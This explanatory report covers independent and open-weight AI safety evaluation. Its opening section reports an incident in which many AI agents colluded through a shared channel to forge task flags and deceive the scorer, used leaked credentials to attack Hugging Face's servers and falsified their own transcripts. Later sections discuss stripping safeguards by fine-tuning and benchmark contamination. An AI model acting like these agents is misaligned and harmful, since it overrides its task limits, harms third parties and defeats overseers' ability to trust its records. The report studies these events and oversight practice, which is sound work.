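The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. The agent proves that it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that about 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into in the specified way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another in the system that supplied their software. From 8 July, about 1,200 agents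 that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but they wrongly believed that the scoring software would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. Hundreds worked on ways to deceive the scorer, and some looked for information about it on Hugging Face. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had left exposed online. On 11 July, another ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Many noted in their written reasoning that it was outside their task, but METR found none that tried to alert a human.

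About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

OpenAI gave this access voluntarily, as the technology newsletter Platformer notes. On 29 July it reached an agreement with METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood did the work, spending six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

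They agreed to answer seven questions:

- Which models took part, and were they in use or only being tested?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason, and how did this change?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate, and how?
- Did ExploitGym itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI requested the question about ExploitGym. The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how much damage the agents had done to security. It also set 13 July as the end of the period under investigation, although agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after that date.

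The investigators could not query the research model. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not repeat the situation with changes, such as different instructions, to see what had caused the model's behaviour. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for the records they wanted. However, they received transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

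The original plan was for a single two-day visit. OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts that it had selected, then about 200 more when the investigators asked for a broader set. The investigators wrote a draft, but warned that they did not know how complete the records were and could not draw confident conclusions.

On the second visit, the investigators checked this by taking a random sample of messages and looking for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could identify the writers of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained about 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. This time, they could trace 99 of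 100 random messages to an agent in the set.

The additional time and records changed what the investigators found. They learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. At least 96 transcripts contained such entries, though all those METR saw were small, obvious tests of the technique. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, its report would probably have left out the falsification.

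Six days was still far too short for three people to read more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol made mistakes that they did not catch for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied, but could not rule it out.

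**Redaction.** OpenAI agreed that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to 30, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed details about the research model's training and the resets that sometimes interrupted the agents' work. At the top of the report, METR stated that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

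METR wrote that it relies on good working relationships with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators after future incidents. This less visible pressure affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, although it stood by its conclusions.

Readers on the forum LessWrong objected to these terms in comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*. One argued that nobody should call a report independent if the company can redact it and refuse access next time. Another complained that the team was too small and its questions too narrow. A third pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice when their records were insufficient.

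The narrow questions seem a bigger problem than the redactions. METR could at least tell readers whether the missing passages mattered, but it could say little about what it had agreed not to examine. For example, the main public account of why the safeguards failed is OpenAI's own technical report, which METR neither checked nor saw before publication. OpenAI says in the report that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings.

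### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

METR's investigation relied partly on conversations with OpenAI staff. About five weeks after METR published its report, *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (Tech Times UK, 2026) covered the dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The article mentioned reports that some sensitive material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

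On 9 October, OpenAI said publicly that an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied firing them over safety or for speaking out. It did not say what the researchers had shared or with whom, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The researchers dispute this account. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him for how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety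 ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the three also warned that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

The public evidence does not settle the dispute. Korbak's description of his job and OpenAI's finding could both be accurate, because an employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still break a rule about what to share. Whoever is right, employees who can't tell what their colleagues did wrong may say less to the next evaluator, even about matters they are allowed to discuss.

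### Evaluators inside the company

In the same letter, the researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, traces this promise to 12 September, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic had already made a similar pledge.

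OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The protocols cover a secure workspace at OpenAI, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can bring out this behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. Apollo Research also obtained the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing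 an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz agrees that it does not provide employee-level access, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily. The pilots go well beyond most earlier arrangements. Apollo Research can study models during training, when OpenAI can still change how it trains them, and will have months to investigate anything odd. But OpenAI still decides which parts of the company evaluators can see, and even the six-week pilot had not finished by early December.

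### Why developers limit access

A developer's most valuable secrets include its weights and its training methods. It cannot take back weights once they have been stolen or published, and a copy on a tester's computers would give thieves another target. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry technical know-how from one to another.

Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by training their own model on its outputs. Raw reasoning is especially useful for this because it shows the steps that led to each answer. Developers therefore have a reason to limit testers' access to raw reasoning, even when the testers have no interest in copying the model.

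Deep access can also be dangerous. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, or pass on a way to get around the developer's filters. Sharing records of real use could expose medical details or business secrets that customers typed in. Company staff also have to prepare the records, set up accounts and answer the testers' questions, often just before a release.

These concerns justify some limits better than others. The risk of theft is a good reason not to send the weights to a small non-profit, but a weaker reason to refuse to run the non-profit's tests on the developer's own computers. Outsiders have more trouble assessing trade secrecy as a reason, because they cannot see what the developer has withheld. A statement like the one at the top of METR's report helps, because someone who has seen the withheld material tells readers whether it affected the conclusions.

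### Secure rooms, enclaves and safe harbours

Developers can protect secrets by bringing testers to their offices. METR worked this way, and OpenAI's embedded assessors will too. Charnock and colleagues suggest further measures from other industries, such as temporary accounts, background checks, logs of every file a visitor opens, and a ban on connecting outside devices to wireless networks. But working on site makes testers' work harder. For example, METR could not confirm some details in its report because it had added them after leaving OpenAI's offices.

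A secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer that keeps data hidden even from the machine's operator, would do a similar job with hardware. In principle, a tester could run private questions on a private model without either side seeing the other's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about its model, such as its test score, without revealing the weights. Charnock and colleagues think both techniques need to become more efficient at large computations before developers can rely on them at scale. Enclaves also require all parties to be online at the same time.

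Developers may sue researchers who test their public products, or close their accounts. A safe harbour is a promise not to do this to people who test in good faith. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still recommending that governments and developers introduce such protections for safety research and auditing. They would protect only auditors who follow established good practice, and they want to ensure that someone remains liable for harm. A safe harbour would make it less risky for researchers to use the access that anyone can buy, but it would not give them deeper access.

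Disclosure rules cover what happens after a tester finds a flaw. Under the procedure software companies have long used, the finder reports the flaw privately, the company has a fixed period to repair it, and the finder can then publish it. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors include disclosure periods. AI models complicate the procedure because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may also defeat another's, so the finder may have to warn several developers. A shared system for warning them was still only a proposal in 2025.

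### Two scales for describing outside tests

A developer can say that outsiders have tested its model whether the testers had four days with a chat interface or four months in its offices. Two scales proposed in January 2026 would make such statements more precise. Charnock and colleagues' scale describes what a tester received, while Brundage and colleagues' describes how much confidence an audit deserves.

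Charnock and colleagues based their scale on the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which asks the developers that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. According to the code, this may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, but it does not explain what these involve. They propose one level for each:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable | Term in the code |
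|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model | Best practice |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A model with much greater abilities | The state of the art |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A drastic change in abilities, or a release that depends on the results | More innovative |

They matched the scale to the code using their own interpretation, and they expect the match to change over time. It is generous to developers, because a company could call its access "best practice" even if testers saw only the model's outputs. Those testers couldn't run the fine-tuning tests that have been so good at revealing suppressed knowledge. The scale is most useful for stating what access a tester had.

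Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which apply to a company's practices as well as its models, so an auditor might examine information security, the internal use of unreleased models and how managers make safety decisions. AAL-1 is the best current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for developers of the most advanced models. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's word. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

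The paper also recommends that audit findings expire when the model or its surroundings change enough to make them unreliable. Its contributors include staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which could gain work if companies adopted the recommendations. They also have more experience of these arrangements than almost anyone else outside the developers.

Neither scale fits the Hugging Face investigation neatly. By Charnock and colleagues' measure, METR had no access to the main model because it could not send the model prompts. But METR read more than a thousand records of what the model had done, which testers with good access to a model might never see. METR could also trace messages to their authors, which let it check for itself that the records were nearly complete. It still had to accept OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted, although it saw no sign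 of redaction.

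## Testing models whose weights are public

Anyone can test or misuse an open-weight model without the developer's permission. Tests of a closed model mainly look at how the finished product behaves with its safeguards in place, but testers of an open-weight model therefore also have to consider the versions that other people could make from it.

### Safeguards that do not survive a download

A closed model's filters, monitoring and account bans depend on the developer's computers, so they have no effect on a copy running somewhere else. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, which helps businesses that want one. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone running the model can switch the filter off.

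A model's trained refusals are part of its weights, so every copy starts with them. A modest amount of further training can remove them, and people share the modified models. Casper (2025) counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face fine-tuned specifically to lack safeguards, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*. Casper and colleagues also report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

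The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, cautions that removing refusals from the largest models may not work and can damage their performance. This difficulty only partly protects the public, because one group that succeeds can share its modified model with everyone else. Tse and colleagues describe how a professional team could strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. People can also weaken refusals by accident. A company that fine-tunes a model on harmless customer service examples may make it less safe without noticing.

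A developer can do little about problems found after a model's weights are public. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

A test of the model as shipped therefore tends to understate the risk. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) calls the difference between a model's dangerous abilities with and without its safeguards the "safety gap". It measured this gap in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with half a billion to 405 billion weights, and found that the gap widened as the models got larger. One would expect this if larger models know more, because their refusals then hide more. The trend also means that a reassuring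 result on a small model may not hold for a larger one from the same developer.

### How often developers test altered versions

In May 2026, the American research organisation RAND published *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review of current practice by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues. They argue that developers mostly use evaluation methods designed for closed models, which miss the risks specific to open weights. They propose four "proportional evaluation" approaches (PE1 to PE4) and check whether open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 met them. Of 37 model families, only one met all four, and most met none.

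Casper and colleagues similarly found that most technical reports on leading open-weight models did not mention any test in which the developer tampered with the model. As of March 2026, gpt-oss was the only such model they knew of whose developer had reported trying to fine-tune it for harm before release.

Some developers may run these tests and keep the results to themselves, but a government or business deciding whether to use a model cannot tell whether they have. Casper and colleagues add that, without shared tests for tampering, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that look good in an evaluation.

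### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make them as dangerous as it could, working mainly with the larger one, gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the methods and findings.

The tests reported in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) were meant to show whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry, or in hacking. They were also meant to show whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. "High" is a level in the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches it if it can meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat.

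The imagined attacker was an expert in machine learning who could collect specialist data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. To imitate this attacker, the team used the training software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, and its refusals fell to nearly 0% while it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version further on biology, with a web browser, and another on hacking exercises.

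Wallace and colleagues compared the biology version with human experts and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below the High level.

| Biology test | What the model has to do | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Lower |
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about know-how that is hard to find in writing | 80% | One point higher |
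| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory instructions | 54% | Lower |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explain what went wrong in unpublished laboratory procedures | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Lower |

The first row shows that testing a released model can be misleading, because its score may reflect refusals rather than knowledge. The released version of gpt-oss scored 0% on Gryphon Free Response because it refused every question. After fine-tuning, it scored above the expert baseline.

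Fine-tuning helped less with practical laboratory problems. The model still fell short of the experts at finding mistakes in procedures, although the team had created extra training data for this skill. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, worked with OpenAI on four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and scored about three to five percentage points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, when both had a browser.

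The team trained the hacking version on 264 exercises, in which the model had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, and then tested it on harder ones written for professionals. Its score rose by less than the margin of error. On simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any task without hints. Removing refusals made no difference here, because the original model had never refused these exercises. Most failures came from weaknesses that had little to do with hacking, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning promising ideas too soon.

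Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional exercises. That many attempts might be practical for an attacker privately searching published software for weaknesses. An attacker breaking into a live system would find it much harder to fail hundreds of times without being noticed.

OpenAI released gpt-oss after its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High capability in either area. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored as well as gpt-oss or nearly as well.

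The second finding concerns marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. By early 2025 there was broad agreement that open releases should be judged this way, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The evidence that gpt-oss added little marginal risk is fairly good. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss an advantage by fine-tuning it but not its open-weight rivals, and it was still only slightly ahead in most of the biology comparisons.

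The evidence on absolute risk is weaker. Most of the tests substituted harmless tasks for dangerous ones. The training sets were small, the tools were basic, and the team did not try restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The results show how dangerous OpenAI managed to make the model, but another team might have made it more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues also identify a problem with relying on marginal risk alone. If each release is only slightly more capable than the last, a series of them could reach a dangerous level without any single release seeming to matter much.

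### What outsiders could check

For gpt-oss, OpenAI asked outside organisations to review its methods, not to repeat the fine-tuning. One reviewer, METR (2025), made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent.

OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that concerned catastrophic risks and ways to improve the tests, and that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not examine whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It received an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from tests of a fine-tuned o4-mini, a different OpenAI model.

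METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA because it was the only one of an earlier set of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. This made it seem especially important in deciding whether a model counted as High. METR asked OpenAI to check the test's reliability. An earlier version turned out to overestimate performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. At METR's suggestion, OpenAI also added training data more like the test. Both changes made the study's main conclusion more reliable.

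OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR counts eight as implemented, including five of the six urgent ones. It considers the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for High capability, only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it judges the evidence as a whole. When METR raised the issue again, the company said that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Readers who see gpt-oss's scores therefore can't tell what score would have stopped its release.

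OpenAI also had to approve METR's published account. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but METR did remove a comparison between the draft and final versions of the paper because OpenAI considers drafts confidential.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, criticise the decision more broadly. They argue that OpenAI measured gpt-oss against a shifting baseline, used its own internal rules and had no external oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed have also appeared.

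The point about oversight is fair if oversight means the power to stop a release, since METR could only advise. It is less fair as a description of the tests themselves, which outsiders helped to improve. The changing baseline is a more serious problem, because each open-weight model becomes part of the baseline for the next one, even if its developer has reported no worst-case tests.

Anyone can now fine-tune the public version of gpt-oss and compare the results with OpenAI's. Repeating OpenAI's original study would be harder. To avoid helping attackers, OpenAI kept its fine-tuned versions private and described its methods only in general terms. A full repetition would also need a similar budget. Public weights have made it easy to test the model in many other ways, but few outsiders could repeat this study, which is the most important test of the model.

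### Do many testers make open models safer?

Supporters of open weights often compare them with open-source software, where many people can find and repair mistakes. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that AI safety may likewise depend on letting more people test and strengthen models. Nvidia sells processors that run these models, so it has a commercial interest in their spread. Tse and colleagues make a similar case, and add that testers can imitate attackers more realistically when they have the same tools as attackers. They also note that people need skill and coordination to act on the findings.

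Open weights bring in more testers. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), for example, compared two setups of Kimi K3, a large Chinese model. One was the developer's own service, with a filter on and the model reasoning before it answered. The other ran the official weights on another company's servers, with no filter and the reasoning turned off. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison with a closed model, because the developer decides whether anyone can use it without the filter. But the audit changed both the filter and the reasoning, so either or both could explain any difference between the two setups.

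SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. TechCrunch first reported the main results, which The Next Web also gives in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. On hacking and biology tasks, GLM-5.2 trailed two leading closed models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, by a few months. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks that could serve both harmful and peaceful purposes. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

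SaferAI therefore learned more about the abilities of the open model, although the closed one was better protected against misuse. To measure what Claude can do, an outsider would need a version from Anthropic that refuses less. Testing a shipped model generally understates the risk, but less so for GLM-5.2, which refused so rarely on these tasks that its normal score already showed much of what a misuser could get from it.

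Finding a problem makes a model safer only if someone fixes it. SaferAI published its findings after GLM-5.2 was public. Z.ai could use them to improve the safeguards in its own service or its next model, but a corrected version of GLM-5.2 would reach only the people who chose to install it.

The comparison with software fails when the flaw in an AI model is that it helps people carry out cyberattacks. When researchers find a security flaw in a web browser, its users are at risk and have a good reason to install the repaired version. With the AI model, the attackers would have to install the correction, and they will keep the old version.

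Other flaws are more like software bugs. A hospital that uses an open-weight model wants to know if the model gives biased advice, or if a hidden instruction in a document can take control of it. The hospital has good reason to install a better version, and it is likely to hear about a problem sooner if more people test the model, but someone still has to tell it. Many products may use the same model, and their operators may not know which version they have.

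Public weights can also help people defend themselves. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 during the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stopped that attack could stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital cannot. Both may be right, since Hugging Face employs many more AI experts than most hospitals.

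Closed models are not secure either. FAR.AI, another safety non-profit, found hundreds of prompts that reliably got around the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the companies can fix these models for every user. Having many testers is therefore most valuable when they can work before the weights are public, or when the people a flaw would harm can install the fix themselves.

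There are also far more models than testers can examine. Casper and colleagues note that hosting sites such as Hugging Face struggle to find and remove models that break their rules, because people upload so many and keep adding more. Tests that involve fine-tuning are especially expensive to run on thousands of models. In practice, testers focus mostly on well-known models and may never examine a dangerous altered version.

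### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can get some of this outside testing done earlier by releasing a model in stages. It might begin with a few trusted testers, then let the public use the model through an interface, and publish the weights last. Until the weights are published, the developer can watch how people use the model, repair its safeguards or cancel the release.

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that SaferAI had tested, only after it had finished its safety tests. It first let selected security organisations test the model under controlled conditions, then opened it to more users. According to Tse and colleagues, the company said it did this because people could use the model for harm as well as good.

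Moonshot AI first released Kimi K3 on 16 July, with the weights due by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Eleven days is enough for a tester to run a prepared set of tasks, but it is a short time to investigate a surprising result. A developer that has already announced a date may also be reluctant to delay the release.

Watching the public send prompts to a hosted model does not show what someone could do by retraining it, and a patient attacker can wait until the weights are released. Casper and colleagues discuss letting users fine-tune the model through an interface before release. If the developer allows harmful training at this stage to study it, misusers have little reason to disguise what they are doing. The developer could then see realistic attempts at misuse while it still controlled the weights.

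Developers might also release only part of a model. In a split deployment, some layers run on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's servers. This is slower because the two parts have to keep exchanging data, and attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small. Nobody knows how much of a large model a developer would have to hold back to prevent this. Encryption could in principle let users run a model without being able to read its weights, but current methods are practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, and leading models are thousands of times larger.

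Özcan and colleagues would go further and make the last stage depend on how capable the model is. Some weights might then be available only to verified users for approved purposes. This would keep many of the research benefits, but the developer would rely on every approved user to keep the weights secure, since a single leak would have the same effect as publishing them.

### Making safeguards harder to remove

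Staged release would matter less if developers could build safeguards that survived retraining, a property researchers call tamper resistance. Casper and colleagues describe this as an unsolved problem. They say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make doing so slow and expensive.

Current defences do not make it very hard to undo a model's safeguards by fine-tuning. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstood fine-tuning on thousands of harmful examples, but when other researchers attack these defences, the best hold for only several hundred training steps (small updates to the weights). Defences that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable or less fluent. Tse and colleagues mention advanced "unlearning" methods that others defeated by fine-tuning on as few as ten examples, none related to the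 dangerous subject.

Even a large improvement might not be enough because, as Casper and colleagues point out, thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An attacker may find it harder to collect suitable training examples than to pay for the computing, but researchers do not know how much of an obstacle this is. Keeping dangerous material out of the original training data has given better results than removing the knowledge later. However, someone can still give such a model the missing information through a textbook or a search tool, so testers need to try this too.

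Tamper resistance is also hard to measure. The result of a fine-tuning attack depends on the training examples and on settings such as how much each step changes the weights, so a defence can withstand one attack and fail against a slightly different one. Testers also measure an attacker's effort in different ways, such as the number of steps, the amount of text or the computing power, which makes their results hard to compare. Most have studied only fine-tuning, although compressing a model or merging it with another can also weaken its safeguards. A developer that calls its model tamper-resistant should therefore say which attacks it tried, who carried them out and how long the safeguards lasted.

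### Stricter triggers before release

Tse and colleagues' call for more cautious warning levels comes from a framework that Z.ai and Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, released in November 2026. The framework adapts an earlier one, from Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, that assumed the developer would keep control of the model.

Both frameworks use "yellow lines", which are early warnings that a developer needs stronger safety measures, and "red lines", which mark unacceptable outcomes. If a closed model does well enough on a hacking test to cause some concern, the developer's filters and checks on customers reduce the risk. An open-weight model with the same score has no such protection, so it should trigger a stronger response at a lower level of ability.

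The framework bases this judgement on four factors:

- where people will use the model, and under what supervision
- who might misuse it, and with what resources
- what a well-resourced group could get it to do after fine-tuning
- how well society could withstand the harm, for example through better computer security or checks on orders for synthetic DNA

Tse and colleagues recommend weighing these factors together rather than setting a separate test for each. This lets developers take changing circumstances into account, but it also leaves them a lot of discretion. Two companies could look at the same results and disagree about how well society would cope, and the one that wants to release its model has a reason to be optimistic.

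Tse and colleagues call worst-case testing with hostile fine-tuning necessary before any open-weight release covered by the framework, which applies to models near the current frontier. They say auditors should have full access to the weights and the model's internal activity, and developers should test again after any important change to the training, the model's tools or the release plan.

The results place a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights, provided the risk would still be acceptable if someone removed the safeguards. In the yellow zone, the developer stages or restricts the release, and in the red zone, the developer suspends it. If new evidence moves a model into the red zone after publication, the developer cannot withdraw it, and other organisations, such as hosting sites, have to help limit the damage.

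The amount of testing also depends on how a model compares with the best closed ones. A model ahead of them needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only simplified tests. This saves effort on models that add little to what is already available, but the best closed models keep improving. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its closed ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology. An open-weight model with the same abilities might now be far enough behind the best closed models to qualify for simplified tests, although it could help a novice just as much as before. Tse and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to review whether small increases in risk have added up over successive releases.

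Z.ai's practice has changed quickly. It published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, then released GLM-5.3 in stages, and by November had helped write these rules. But the rules are voluntary, and each developer decides which zone its model belongs in.

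## What open training data and code add to safety testing

Someone who downloads a model's weights can measure what the model does, but usually can't tell where it learned to do it. If the model passes a hacking test, the answers may have been in its training data. If it seems to lack knowledge of a dangerous virus, the developer may have kept the subject out of the data or only suppressed the knowledge afterwards. The difference matters because a little fine-tuning often brings suppressed knowledge back.

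A tester who also has the training data and code can search the data for test questions, match a model's answers to training documents, and retrain the model without some of those documents. Olmo 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is one of the few models that allow all three. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a release with about six trillion tokens of pretraining text, smaller datasets for each later stage, the code for filtering and training, and copies of the model saved during training. The paper compares it with three other fully open projects: Marin from Stanford, Apertus from Switzerland, and K2-V2 from the group LLM360.

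These models are well behind the leading ones. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights. It roughly matched Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model of the same size, on competition mathematics, but scored ten points lower on a set of hard science questions. Testers can learn a lot from Olmo 3 about how data shapes a model, but their findings may not apply to much larger models.

### Searching the data for test questions

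The simplest search looks in the training data for an exact run of words from each test question. It misses reworded questions.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) describes a search of Olmo 3's training data for texts similar in meaning to test questions. The researchers converted the questions and the training texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts mean similar things. They then retrieved the closest matches and had a language model judge a sample of them. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, they found many exact copies and a few reworded ones. Most of the other close matches were much easier puzzles of the same type, so similarity alone does not prove contamination.

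The search covered all the data from Olmo 3's final training stages but only a random 1% of the earlier data, so it had a 99% chance of missing a question that appears only once in the earlier data. Finding copies also doesn't show how much they helped the model. For example, the search alone can't show how much of the best Olmo 3 model's 80% score on ZebraLogic comes from memory.

*SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents another tool, which compares texts word by word but accepts near matches, and can search trillions of tokens. Its developers list 36 test items that only this looser search flagged, and they checked each one by hand. One match was a passage about direct and alternating current that paraphrased a test item.

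In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) found signs of leaked test questions in the training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. They also found that the filters developers use to select high-quality web pages tend to give leaked test questions very high scores, so a developer can increase contamination by accident. If a filter keeps the top-scoring tenth of pages and every leaked question is among them, those questions become ten times as common in the remaining data. Outsiders could discover this only because they had the filters as well as the data.

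Even with a fully open model, searching the training data shows only what is in the published files. Godey and colleagues point out that outsiders can hardly verify that the developer trained on exactly those files, because repeating the training would cost too much.

### Training on the test on purpose

Gaperon is a family of fully open French and English models from Inria, the French research institute for computer science. Its developers wanted to know what a model would gain if its developer cheated. They trained a partly trained model with 8 billion weights on another 100 billion tokens of ordinary text mixed with questions from the tests they would later use. The table compares the resulting model, Garlic, with Pepper, a version trained on practice questions for some tests but not on the test questions themselves.

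| Test | Leaked to Garlic? | Pepper | Garlic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense QA | Yes | 42% | 72% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Yes | 43% | 62% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | Yes | 72% | 75% |
| CareQA (medicine) | No | 39% | 56% |
| PROST (physical reasoning) | No | 33% | 34% |
| StoryCloze (story endings) | No | 74% | 75% |
| ANLI (logical inference) | No | 41% | 40% |

For the four tests that were not leaked, the Garlic scores come from a version whose last training stage was 16% test material.

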